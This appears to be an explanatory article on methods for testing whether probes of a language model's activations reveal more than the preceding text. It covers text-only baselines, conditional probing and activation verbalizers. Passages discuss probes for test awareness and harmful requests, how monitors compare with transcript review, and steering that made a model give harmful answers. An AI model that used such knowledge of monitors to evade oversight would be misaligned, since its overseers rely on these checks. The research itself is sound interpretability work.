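# Forced-prefix and text-matched controls: testing whether a language model's activations show more than the text before them

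## What an internal reading can owe to the text before it

Forced-prefix and text-matched controls test claims about what goes on inside a language model. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, and use them to try to tell whether the model has settled on an answer, is lying, or has recognised a test as a test. But the model computes those numbers from the text. If it has just written that a scenario looks staged, a signal labelled "test awareness" may only reflect that sentence, and a person could have learned the same thing from the transcript. In a text-matched control, researchers compare cases where the words, or some stated feature of them, are the same but the property under study differs. In a forced-prefix control, they write part of the model's text for it and check whether the signal changes with it.

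### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers that transform it. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token position. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies a model with 48 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers each, so a text of a thousand tokens produces 48,000 activations. What the layers do depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model.

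An operation in the model's layers, called attention, lets each position draw on the activations at other positions. In a decoder, the standard design for chatbots, those other positions are all earlier in the text. The activation at a full stop can therefore contain information about a question forty words earlier, even though the full stop itself gives no information about that question.

To generate text, the model turns its last activation at the newest position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats.

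Researchers can also supply the tokens themselves instead of letting the model choose them, which is called teacher forcing. A forced prefix is text that the experimenter puts where the model would otherwise have written its own. If it opens the model's reply, it is called a prefill. In a replay, the supplied tokens are the same ones the model wrote in an earlier run with the same context. The word "prefix" alone means all the text up to the point where a researcher reads an activation, including the instructions, the question and whatever the model has written so far.

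Researchers usually take the reading with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Researchers collect activations from many texts with known labels, fit the coefficients on most of them and test the probe on the rest.

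### A probe that reads "yes"

Suppose someone asks a model whether 397 is a prime number and tells it to reason before it answers yes or no. The model writes that 397 is odd, that its digits add up to 19 and so 3 does not divide it, and that it ends in neither 0 nor 5. It then tries 7, which leaves a remainder of 5, and 11, which leaves a remainder of 1. Only 13, 17 and 19 remain to be checked. At this point, about halfway through the reasoning, a probe that researchers trained to predict the model's final answer predicts "yes". Some lines later the model writes "yes". The model may have settled on its answer by the halfway point, but there are also more ordinary explanations for the probe's prediction.

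One is that the text already makes "yes" the likely answer. Of the 82 numbers between 12 and 400 that are not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11, 73 are prime. A reader who knows only that 397 passed those five tests would therefore have about a nine in ten chance of being right by guessing "yes". Text can help in this way without stating an answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a second model answered questions after being given a written chain of reasoning. Removing every sentence that declared an answer lowered its score on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, by only about half a percentage point. Cutting the reasoning back from its end also suggested that the useful material was spread through the text.

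The model may also be about to write "yes" for some other reason. If its next line is going to be "Does 13 leave a remainder? Yes", the activation just before that "Yes" has to favour the word, whatever the model will conclude about 397. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. Just before a model named a wrong candidate in its reasoning, the paper's probe recovered that candidate 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer 22.1% of the time, close to chance.

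A probe's output can also depend on the topic of the question. A question set may use mostly primes in its number questions and mostly false statements in its geography questions. A probe fitted on that set can score well by telling arithmetic from geography, but it would also output "yes" for 391, which is not prime (17 × 23).

The last explanation, which is what makes probes interesting, is that the model may have an answer of its own. Its training data may have included 397 in lists of primes. In that case, "yes" could be present in the activations at the end of the question, before the first division, and the written reasoning would not affect the answer. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a high probe score is consistent with any of them.

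### Nothing enters except the text

A fact about how decoders compute shapes every control that could tell the explanations apart. Write $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ for the tokens up to position $t$ and $h_t$ for the activation there at some chosen layer. Then

$$h_t = f(\text{weights},\ x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) builds on the property that the activation at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The model carries no separate memory from one token to the next. Sampling adds randomness only to the choice of the next token, which then appears in the text. This description applies to a standard decoder run without intervention, but not to a design that passes vectors forward without turning them into tokens.

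It follows that, for a fixed model, the activation carries no information about any property beyond what the full prefix carries. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which in words is that processing a piece of data cannot add information to it. Let $Y$ be the property, say the answer that the model will finally give. Let $X$ be the prefix and $A$ the activation, both varying over a large collection of texts. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The theorem gives

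$$I(Y;A) \le I(Y;X), \qquad \text{and here also} \qquad I(Y;A \mid X) = 0.$$

The second statement is the stronger one: to someone who already has the prefix, the activation adds nothing. The proof is short. The information that $X$ and $A$ jointly carry about $Y$ splits up in two ways,

$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;A \mid X) \;=\; I(Y;A) + I(Y;X \mid A).$$

$X$ and the weights determine $A$, so $A$ adds no information once they are known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

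Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this argument to probing and showed that the vectors that BERT, an older language model, computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, likewise state that when a model reasons in writing, a probe of its activations can do no better than a probe of the text so far, provided neither probe is limited in what it can compute.

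The proof holds even though the activations produce the final answer, because it does not depend on the direction of causation. Suppose researchers let the model continue a hundred times from the halfway point of the 397 example, and it ends with "yes" in ninety of those runs. An ideal reading of the activation could reveal the ninety per cent, but not how any particular run will end, because that depends on random draws that have not happened yet. A reader with the prefix and a copy of the model could also get the ninety per cent by running the continuations.

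The inequality also applies from layer to layer. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) contains a proof that in a deterministic model, each layer holds at most as much information about a property of the input as the layer before it. This is true of a whole layer, with all its positions, but it need not hold at a single position, because attention brings in information from other positions. At the input, the full stop after "leaves a remainder of 1" is the same vector as any other full stop, but twenty layers later it may reflect the entire question. A probe at one position can therefore improve from layer to layer without violating the theorem, and the improvement is not evidence of information from outside the text.

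In principle, the whole prefix survives in a single activation. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, for practically any weights that ordinary training can produce, two different prompts give different activations at their last token. They looked for exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models and found none. Someone could build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which summarizes the proof, notes that it also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Subject to these caveats, the inequality becomes an equality, $I(Y;A) = I(Y;X)$. A probe's correct answer therefore doesn't by itself show that the model computed that answer, because a large enough probe could recover "397" from the activation and do the primality test itself.

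The argument has three conditions, and a researcher can break each of them. First, the model must be fixed, because two models with different weights produce different activations from the same text, and those activations can reveal which model produced them. Second, the prefix must be complete. If the text reader gets the reasoning but not a hidden system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation), a reader of the activations can easily do better just because the activations also carry information from that prompt. Third, the activations must not be altered during the run.

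### Replaying the model's own words

The same formula settles whether a model's activations could contain a mark showing that the model wrote a passage itself rather than received it. This question comes up whenever researchers supply text to a model.

At the halfway point of the 397 example, the software computed $h_t$ from the tokens so far while the model was writing. If a researcher later feeds the same tokens to the same model by teacher forcing, $f$ returns the same vector and the probe outputs "yes" as before. This is because $f$ does not depend on whether token 50 was randomly sampled or read from a file. When all the tokens are identical, no probe can distinguish text the model wrote from text supplied to it.

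The prefix includes every token, even the invisible markers that show whose turn it is in a conversation. If a researcher copies reasoning out of the model's turn and pastes it into the user's turn, the result is a new prefix. The prefix also changes if the software splits the same text differently the second time, with "397" as one token in the original and three in the copy. A model can also respond to a passage that it would have been unlikely to write, but that passage differs in its tokens from what the model wrote.

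Real computers satisfy the formula only approximately. They round after each operation, so $(a+b)+c$ need not equal $a+(b+c)$, and the result can depend on the order of the additions, which varies with how the software processes the text. During writing, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes, each step sends only the newest token through the layers and fetches the results for earlier tokens from a store called the key-value cache. A replay often processes the whole text in one pass. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared cached writing with recomputation from scratch in three open models on school mathematics problems. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent, but in a common 16-bit number format they led to different output in every condition, even under greedy decoding. With 32-bit numbers, the differences in output vanished.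 On commercial servers, output can also vary with batch size, the number of requests processed together. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines that attributes most of the inconsistency to batch size.

Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, tested replay directly in a 14-billion-parameter model working on difficult science questions. Feeding the model its own tokens one at a time restored the original order of computation and, as the formula predicts, reproduced the original cache bit for bit in all twelve cases he checked. A single pass over the same tokens did not reproduce the cache exactly. In a 16-bit format, the stored values differed by about 1.2% overall, and 166 of 200 continuations eventually diverged, although the most probable next token was the same every time. In 32-bit arithmetic, the difference shrank to about four parts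 in a million, and none of the 200 continuations changed. The experiment covers one family of models on one machine, so the counts may not carry over to others.

Lorup's result is a small exception to the data-processing argument, because it shows that activations can contain something about the future that the tokens do not. He swapped the complete caches between the two kinds of run without changing the tokens, and in all 67 cases where the continuations differed, the text that followed matched the cache. Rounding left over from earlier computation had thus determined which of two continuations the model produced, and in his main comparison 49 of 200 final answers changed with it. It is hard to see how this would help a probe for "yes", since there is no reason for the rounding to differ systematically between yes and no. Still, anyone comparing a supplied text with a written one should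 first replay the written one and see how far the probe's reading moves, because rounding alone could explain a difference of that size. The movement can be tiny. Han and colleagues' main measure, the gap between their two readouts after allowance for chance, was .696 in the main analysis and .694 when they extracted the activations again by teacher forcing. A large shift in replay most likely means that some token, marker or setting differed.

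### Four claims that an experiment can test

In an undisturbed decoder, the text determines every activation. People who say that a probe has found "the model's own representation" of an answer often mean something that the text does not determine, and no such thing exists there. The phrase could still be useful in at least four narrower senses. These require different experiments, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

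The **beyond-text claim** is that the activation makes a property easier to predict than it is for a stated text reader working from the same prefix. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the inequality assumes a reader with unlimited time and skill. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which has the same information about its topic as the plain version but is no use to a reader without the key. The claim is therefore about usable information, which depends on the reader. In the 397 example, the activation may well give better predictions than a reader that only counts the divisors already excluded, but worse predictions than one that can test for primality.

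The control for this claim is a text-only baseline, a predictor that is given the same prefix but none of the activations. Subhnil and colleagues ran one against a probe that predicted whether a long piece of mathematical reasoning would end in a correct answer. The probe ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 81% of the time. A classifier using eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, did so 77% or 78% of the time, depending on the size of the model. The probe's lead was statistically reliable but smaller than the five points the team had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that the activations added anything. Measured differences of this kind can even have the wrong sign. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors, which reflect the whole sentence, with vectors for single words out of context. In six of eleven languages, the estimate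 for parts of speech favoured the single words. The true quantities cannot differ in that direction, so the result shows how much the estimates depend on the probe and the amount of training data.

The **context claim** holds if the activation on a fixed stretch of text varies with something else, such as an earlier instruction or the model's weights. Testing it requires a text-matched control. For example, a researcher could put the same five divisions for 397, token for token, after the remark "A colleague has confirmed that this number is prime", and then after the remark that it is not. If the probe's reading on the divisions changes, the divisions cannot be the reason. Nadaf used a text-matched control to look for directions in activation space that correspond to a kind of speaker. He had the model write a response under a neutral instruction, then processed that response once after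 an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. A checksum confirmed that the response tokens were identical, so the difference in activations must come from the instructions. But the instructions are also text in the prefix, so this comparison alone cannot distinguish a lasting change in how the model handles the response from an echo of the word "reckless".

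The **persistence claim** is that the signal keeps its value even when the recent prefix contradicts it. To test this, the researcher might follow the division by 11 with the forced text "17 × 23 = 397, so 397 is not prime." The arithmetic is wrong, since 17 × 23 is 391. If the probe still reads "yes" after this sentence, it is responding to something other than the latest statement, perhaps the question together with what the weights encode about 397. If the reading flips to "no", the signal has changed with the text. That counts against persistence, though the model may have had an answer and dropped it after the false line.

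A signal can satisfy all of these and still have no effect on the model's behaviour. The **use claim** is that the model's later behaviour depends on the signal. Reading activations cannot establish this, so the control changes them while keeping the text the same. In patching, the researcher replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another, for instance by inserting the activation from the halfway point of a run on 391 at the matching point of the run on 397. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations, such as the direction that the probe associates with "no". If the model then denies that 397 is prime, and an equally large change in a random direction has no such effect, the signal affects the answer.

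In another example, from Nadaf's study, adding the reckless-speaker directions to the activations of an untouched model produced harmful answers to unrelated questions in up to 45.4% of judged responses at the strongest doses, while random vectors of the same size left the rate flat. During such an intervention, the activation no longer depends only on the weights and the prefix. An experiment must break this dependence to give the activation an effect separate from that of the text.

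## Comparing the probe with a reader that sees only the text

The claim that the activations show more than the text depends on how the probe compares with a reader that sees only the text. If that reader predicts the property just as well, the activations add nothing for anyone who could run it on the transcript. Most of the effort goes into making the comparison fair, because small choices in the set-up can favour either the probe or the reader.

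### Building the text reader

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the more careful comparisons. It tests whether a model writing a story has information in its activations about events it has not yet written. Four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the instruction "Write a long story". Another language model then marked 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the outside world, with more than one label allowed. At the end of each event, a probe predicted the labels of the next event, the one after it, and so on.

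Jung and colleagues gave their text reader the story up to the exact character where they had recorded the activation. A few extra characters can spoil the comparison because, as in the 397 example, a reader that gets one more token than the probe may get the "yes" itself. Tokens don't always end where sentences do, so the team excluded any position where the token with the final full stop also contained the start of later text. If the reader gets less text than the probe, the probe benefits from words the reader lacks. They could safely leave out the instruction, however, because it was the same in every example and so couldn't help to tell the examples apart.

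Both predictors also need the same split into training and test data. Events in one story share characters and style, so if a story's events appear in both sets, either predictor can score well by recognising the story. The team therefore kept each story within a single set, with 300 stories per model for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for the test.

The probe and the text-only reader should also be scored on the same labels with the same measure. Accuracy is a poor measure when the property is rare. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies a model that should speak up at only about 13% of the decision points in a conversation, so a predictor that always outputs "stay silent" is right about 87% of the time. Researchers often use the AUC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5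 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Equal tuning effort is harder to arrange. Jung and colleagues used logistic regression for both the probe and the text readers. This is the weighted sum from the previous section, with its output converted into a probability. For both, they tried the same five strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The probe still had an advantage because they picked its layer from the 40 to 64 layers of each model, whereas each text reader had a single version of its input. They picked the layer without using the test stories, so the choice does not directly inflate the test score, but it gave the probe more chances to find a good representation. Choosing among several embedding models or several lengths of recent text would give the text reader a comparable advantage.

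The comparison also depends on how strong the reader is. The weakest readers use only length or position. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, used a probe on a model's activations to predict whether the model would soon need to look up something that had dropped out of its working context. The probe's AUC was 0.765, against 0.549 for a predictor based on metadata such as context length and the number of turns. This rules out the explanation that the probe only detects a long conversation, but it shows little about how well a reader of the words could do.

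A stronger reader uses word counts, usually weighted by TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight. Counts of single words ignore order, so "3 divides it but 5 does not" and "5 divides it but 3 does not" have the same counts. A better option is to train a simple classifier on the output of an embedding model, which turns the whole passage into one vector that reflects order and meaning. A language model given the prefix and a question about the property is stronger still. The text monitor in *Reasoning Theater*, discussed in a later section, is an example. However, a prompted model has not been trained on the labelled examples and may apply a vague label such as "the world changed" differently from the annotators. Fine-tuning it on the probe's training set removes that disadvantage.

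### Usable information

A gap between two AUCs is hard to interpret because the two predictors may be right about different examples. Hewitt and colleagues proposed a better comparison based on a theory of usable information, which measures how well a limited predictor can do with a given input.

Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of predictors, for instance all logistic regressions. Each member $f$ takes an input $R$ and returns a probability for every value of the property $Y$. The uncertainty that remains for this family is

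$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big].$$

The quantity inside the expectation is the loss. It is 0 bits when the predictor gives the true value a probability of 1, and 1 bit when it gives it a probability of one half. The infimum is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach or approach. The usable information in the activation $A$ is the reduction in loss compared with having no input at all:

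$$I_{\mathcal V}(A \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid A).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contained every possible function, this would be ordinary mutual information, and by the data-processing inequality an activation could hold no more of it than the text does. When $\mathcal V$ is restricted, the model's layers can compute things that no function in $\mathcal V$ can, so an activation can hold more usable information than the text about whether 397 is prime.

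Let $B$ be the text reader's version of the prefix, such as its word counts or its embedding. The usual comparison, which Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing, subtracts one score from the other. Conditional probing gives the second predictor both inputs:

$$\text{baselined:}\quad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid A)$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad I_{\mathcal V}(A \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, A)$$

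The formulas differ only in the last term, but they can give results with opposite signs for the same activation. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a reader given only the word does well. An activation might encode part of speech only for the exceptions, such as "water" used as a verb. A probe using only that activation would do worse than the word reader, so the subtraction would be negative. Combining the activation with the word would correct the word reader's remaining errors, so the conditional gain would be positive.

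Hewitt and colleagues found a milder case of this in ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. Baselined probing measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, an apparent loss with depth. When they conditioned on the word vectors, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was in information that the word itself already supplies.

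To run the test, a researcher trains one classifier on $B$ and $A$ together and another on $B$ alone, then compares their losses on new texts. If the reader is a language model, $B$ can be its predicted probability, but only for texts it wasn't trained on. Otherwise its predictions will be more reliable on the classifier's training texts than on new ones, and the combined classifier will learn to ignore the activations. The true conditional gain is never negative, because the combined classifier can give the activations zero weight. But with several thousand extra inputs and only a few hundred texts, the classifier can easily overfit, which can make the measured gain negative.

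The figures in the following example are invented. The property has two equally common values, yes and no, so a predictor with no input has a loss of 1 bit.

| Text reader | Loss with text alone | Loss with text and activations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.60 bits | 0.45 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.46 bits | 0.45 bits | 0.01 bits |

A loss of 0.60 bits corresponds to giving the true value a typical probability of 66%, and a loss of 0.45 bits to 73%. The activations are the same in both rows. Nearly all of the 0.15 bits that the activations add to word counts was available from the text, to a reader able to use it. A researcher who had tried only word counts could truthfully report this gain, but many people would take it to mean that the model has information that the text lacks.

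It is also doubtful whether the remaining 0.01 bits are real. Suppose the difference between the two classifiers' losses on a single text has a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. With 1,000 independent test texts, the standard error of the average difference is then about 0.0095 bits, nearly as large as the gain. It would take 3,600 texts for a gain of 0.01 bits to be two standard errors above zero. Even then, the gain might be too small to matter, which is why Subhnil and colleagues set a minimum in advance.

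### How the margin depends on the reader

Jung and colleagues tried enough text readers to show how the result changes with their strength. Their measure, average precision, also rewards good ranking, but a predictor with no information scores the share of positive examples rather than 0.5. For the labels of the next event, the scores were:

| Predictor | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
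| No information | .472 | .430 | .473 | .466 |
| Length | .541 | .520 | .590 | .513 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | .539 | .542 | .608 | .528 |
| Embedding of the whole prefix | .572 | .575 | .673 | .575 |
| Average of embeddings, one per stretch of story | .611 | .602 | .660 | .567 |
| Embedding of the last three sentences | .622 | .609 | .653 | .590 |
| Activations | .701 | .643 | .754 | .656 |

The probe has the highest score in every column, but the best text reader achieves between 65% and 84% of the probe's improvement over no information, depending on the model. The team's main test compared the probe with the better of two text readers, the whole-prefix and averaged embeddings. The probe's lead was statistically reliable in all four models, ranging from .041 to .090. That test left out the embedding of the last three sentences, which was the best text reader for three of the models. Including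 it reduces the lead to between .034 and .081.

From the second event onwards, the probe did not reliably outperform both main text readers in any model, and for Gemma's fourth event the better text reader was ahead by .022. The probe still predicted labels better than no information for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma. Without a text reader, this would look like evidence that the models plan several events in advance. But someone who has read only the text can also predict later events. For example, a quarrel between two characters makes a later reconciliation or break more likely.

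The remaining case is the next event, where the claim that activations show more than the text holds against the readers tested. Jung and colleagues point out that they have not tried stronger readers. An obvious candidate is a capable language model given the story so far and asked what kind of event will follow. Some of the probe's remaining lead may also come from the words the model is about to write, which a separate control would need to test.

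Some test sets are designed to be hard for a text reader. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes for harmful requests with several text readers on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts contain the same alarming words as the unsafe ones, so "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe but "How can I kill a person?" is not. Each predictor was tested on types of prompt that were absent from its training data. The best text reader, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.679 for counts of single words and 0.508 for prompt length. The probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 across four models.

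The gap of 0.15 to 0.20 shows that the probes do more than match keywords. It does not show that they detect more than a reader could get from the text, because all of the text-only readers counted characters or words, and XSTest uses prompts written so that keywords would not be enough. An embedding of "kill a Python process" may well reflect that the sentence is about computers, but Tsatsos did not test a reader that uses embeddings.

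Tsatsos then applied the predictors, still trained on XSTest, to prompts from OR-Bench, which has 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The text reader's AUC fell to 0.640, and the probes' AUCs fell by more, to between 0.669 and 0.840. For one of the four models, the probe led the text reader by only 0.03, and their confidence intervals overlapped. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests, 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

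How much a probe can add to the text depends on the kind of label. Whether a request is harmful is a property of the request, and both benchmarks use labels that were assigned without looking inside any model. A text reader as good as the original labelling process would match those labels perfectly, so no probe could do better. At most, activations could let us predict such labels more easily or with less computation. Predicting what a model will do next is different, because a reader that sees only the text has to work out how that model will respond to it.

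### When the probe has more text than the reader

Mendi and Bent studied a property of the second kind. They wanted to know when Qwen3-8B, a model that can either reason in writing or answer straight away, decides whether to join a group conversation. They trained probes to predict the decision and compared them with a word-count reader of the conversation.

Before the model began to reason, the probe's AUC was 0.664 and the word-count reader's was 0.631, a difference no larger than the variation between random splits of the data. The probe's AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late in the reasoning.

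The first comparison is fair but weak. The second is unfair because the probe read activations at the end of the reasoning, while the word-count reader still saw only the conversation. By then the model may have written a sentence such as "I should stay silent", which the probe's activation would reflect. Mendi and Bent report no score for a reader of the reasoning itself, and that score is needed to interpret the late jump. If a reader of the conversation and the reasoning also scored around 0.97, the jump would only show that the model writes down its conclusion near the end. If a strong reader of the same text stayed near 0.63, the activations would make the decision far easier to predict than the text alone does.

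Mendi and Bent raise this problem about another of their probes, which predicted the model's stated reason for speaking. They warn that, once the reasoning is complete, the probe may be recovering the reason from the text the model has just produced. The same must be true of the probe that predicts the decision.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model to decide without any reasoning. The probe and the word-count predictor had the same prefix, and their AUCs were 0.997 and 0.621. This large gap was measured at the point where the model is about to output its decision. The activation there has to favour one decision or the other, and anyone could find out which by letting the model produce one more token. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that word counts are a poor substitute for the fine-tuned model.

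The type of text can also change the result. Most of these experiments used three-line extracts. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found that the probe did modestly better than the text reader even before the reasoning started, so they claim near-parity only for the extracts.

### Models that describe activations in words

A probe can only predict what researchers trained it to predict. An activation verbalizer, a language model that receives a target model's activations in place of ordinary tokens, is more flexible because it can describe the activations or answer questions about them. The text-only comparison is more important for a verbalizer than for a probe, because a verbalizer has learned a great deal about the world before it receives any activations.

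*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined two such methods on questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate them. For instance, the target model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. LIT gives the verbalizer the activations from every position at one layer and requires fine-tuning. Patchscopes gives it a single activation and needs no training when the target and verbalizer are the same model. For the text-only baseline, the same language model received the original text and the question, but no activations.

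With Llama 3.1, LIT and the baseline both answered 64% of the questions correctly, averaged over six categories. Patchscopes scored 38%, even though it was marked correct if any of several outputs contained the answer. With Ministral, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. LIT did better than the Llama baseline at naming an athlete's sport (84% to 76%) but worse at matching foods to countries. Since the baseline matched or beat both methods on average, a high score on these questions is not evidence that a verbalizer has found anything in the activations beyond the input.

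The team then showed one way a verbalizer could get such scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They applied it to the activations for the test questions and gave the reconstructed text, errors included, to an ordinary Llama model along with the question. This scored about 64% averaged over the six categories, against 61% for LIT with activations from the same layer. The reconstruction step is a practical counterpart to the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts give different activations. The experiment shows that a verbalizer could recover the input and then answer from general knowledge, without using anything the target model had worked out, though it doesn't prove that verbalizers work this way.

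To find out whose knowledge the answers reflect, Li and colleagues invented people and their attributes, then fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. The verbalizer had never seen the biographies, so it could answer correctly only by getting the facts from the target. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer had learned about the invented people. A faithful description of the target would then contain no correct answers, but 12% to 50% of the verbalizers' answers were correct. Some were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even the guesses came from the verbalizer and not the target. The reverse experiment is an easy control to run for any method of this type, because it needs only a fact that the verbalizer knows and the target does not.

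A newer method doesn't use questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. But the preceding text determines the activation, so a good summary of that text is also a good description by this standard. The team first trained both models on summaries of the preceding text, and this alone accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raised the figure to between 60% and 80%.

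The descriptions can include plainly false statements about the text, such as naming a particular king when the text only refers to his dynasty. A claim that the model suspects a test or is planning a rhyme therefore needs its own text-only comparison. The simplest is to show the same transcript to a capable language model and ask what it would infer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked one claim by a different method. In a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then changed the rhyme about half the time.

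### If the text reader can do the task itself

A serious objection to text-only baselines is that they may match the probe even when the model under study represents the fact being probed. Suppose a fine-tuned language model reads the reasoning about 397 and predicts the final answer as well as the probe does. It may do so by testing for primality itself, in which case its score reveals nothing about the model under study, which might still represent 397 as prime. We would even expect a competent model to represent facts that are plain from its input, and a good text reader will always do well on such facts. On this view, a text reader's success means less the stronger the reader is.

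The objection cannot be fully answered, because no probe can outperform every possible text reader. The text reader could be a copy of the target model with a classifier attached to the same layer that the probe uses. If training leaves the copy's weights unchanged, this reader is the probe. With enough data and competent training, it cannot do worse than the probe. The statement $I(Y; A \mid X) = 0$ in the previous section also implies this limit. A beyond-text claim therefore only makes sense if it specifies the reader, and the most informative choice is the strongest one that people could realistically use instead of the probe.

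Despite this objection, a beyond-text claim fails if the named reader predicts the property as well as the probe does by any means, including by solving the problem itself. Someone who monitors an AI system needs to know whether the reader can do this when deciding whether a probe would catch anything that a review of the transcripts would miss. The probe may still be worth installing because it takes less compute, since the model computes the activations anyway.

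Parity between the probe and the text reader cannot refute the context, persistence or use claims. In a test of the context claim, the reader sees the same fixed stretch of text in both conditions, so it gives the same output in both, however skilled it is. For the persistence claim, the informative cases are those where the signal and the latest text conflict. In ordinary transcripts the two usually agree, which is one reason for parity, so scores on those transcripts don't show whether the signal will persist when the latest text conflicts with it.

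The use claim is also independent of whether the probe beats a text reader. In the rhyme experiment, a text reader could probably predict "rabbit" from the carrot and the line ending in "grab it", as many people would, yet changing the activation still changed the rhyme. A probe can also outperform its text readers without providing a way to control the model. Jung and colleagues added their probe's direction for social events to the activations of OLMo and Gemma as the models wrote new stories. In OLMo, adding the direction at a moderately high strength raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered the share by 24. Gemma had the highest probe scores of the four models and clearly beat its text readers, but no strength moved its stories in both intended directions, and the highest strengths made them incoherent.

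## Holding the words fixed and changing the context or the model

A text-only baseline measures how much can be predicted from the words alone. A text-matched control tests the context claim by keeping the words identical in all conditions while something else changes, so the words can't be used to tell the conditions apart. If the probe's output on those words still changes, the words cannot be the reason.

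### One reply behind two instructions

In contrastive teacher forcing, a model processes the same reply after each of two opposed instructions. Nadaf used this method to look for the reckless and careful speakers described in the first section. He started with a set of questions, each paired with two system prompts that were alike except for the description of the speaker. One described "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", the other a writer whose guidance is cautious and helpful. For each question he took four steps:

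1. The model answered the question under a neutral system prompt, which asked for a direct and concise answer and did not mention a speaker. Decoding was greedy. Neither of the opposed prompts could influence the wording, because the model had not yet seen them.
2. He ran the model over that answer twice by teacher forcing, once after the reckless prompt and the question, and once after the careful prompt and the question.
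3. He computed a hash, a short checksum, of the list of token numbers in the reply for each run and required the two to match. Comparing the visible characters would not be enough, because the same characters can split into different tokens.
4. He averaged the activations over the reply in each run and subtracted one average from the other.

If the model had instead written its own replies, those under the reckless prompt would probably have contained reckless advice, and a probe could have distinguished the two sets by their wording.

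Write $c^+$ and $c^-$ for the two system prompts, $q$ for the question and $r_1, \ldots, r_T$ for the tokens of the reply. With $f$ as in the first section, the result at one layer is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[f(\text{weights}, c^+, q, r_1, \ldots, r_t) - f(\text{weights}, c^-, q, r_1, \ldots, r_t)\Big].$$

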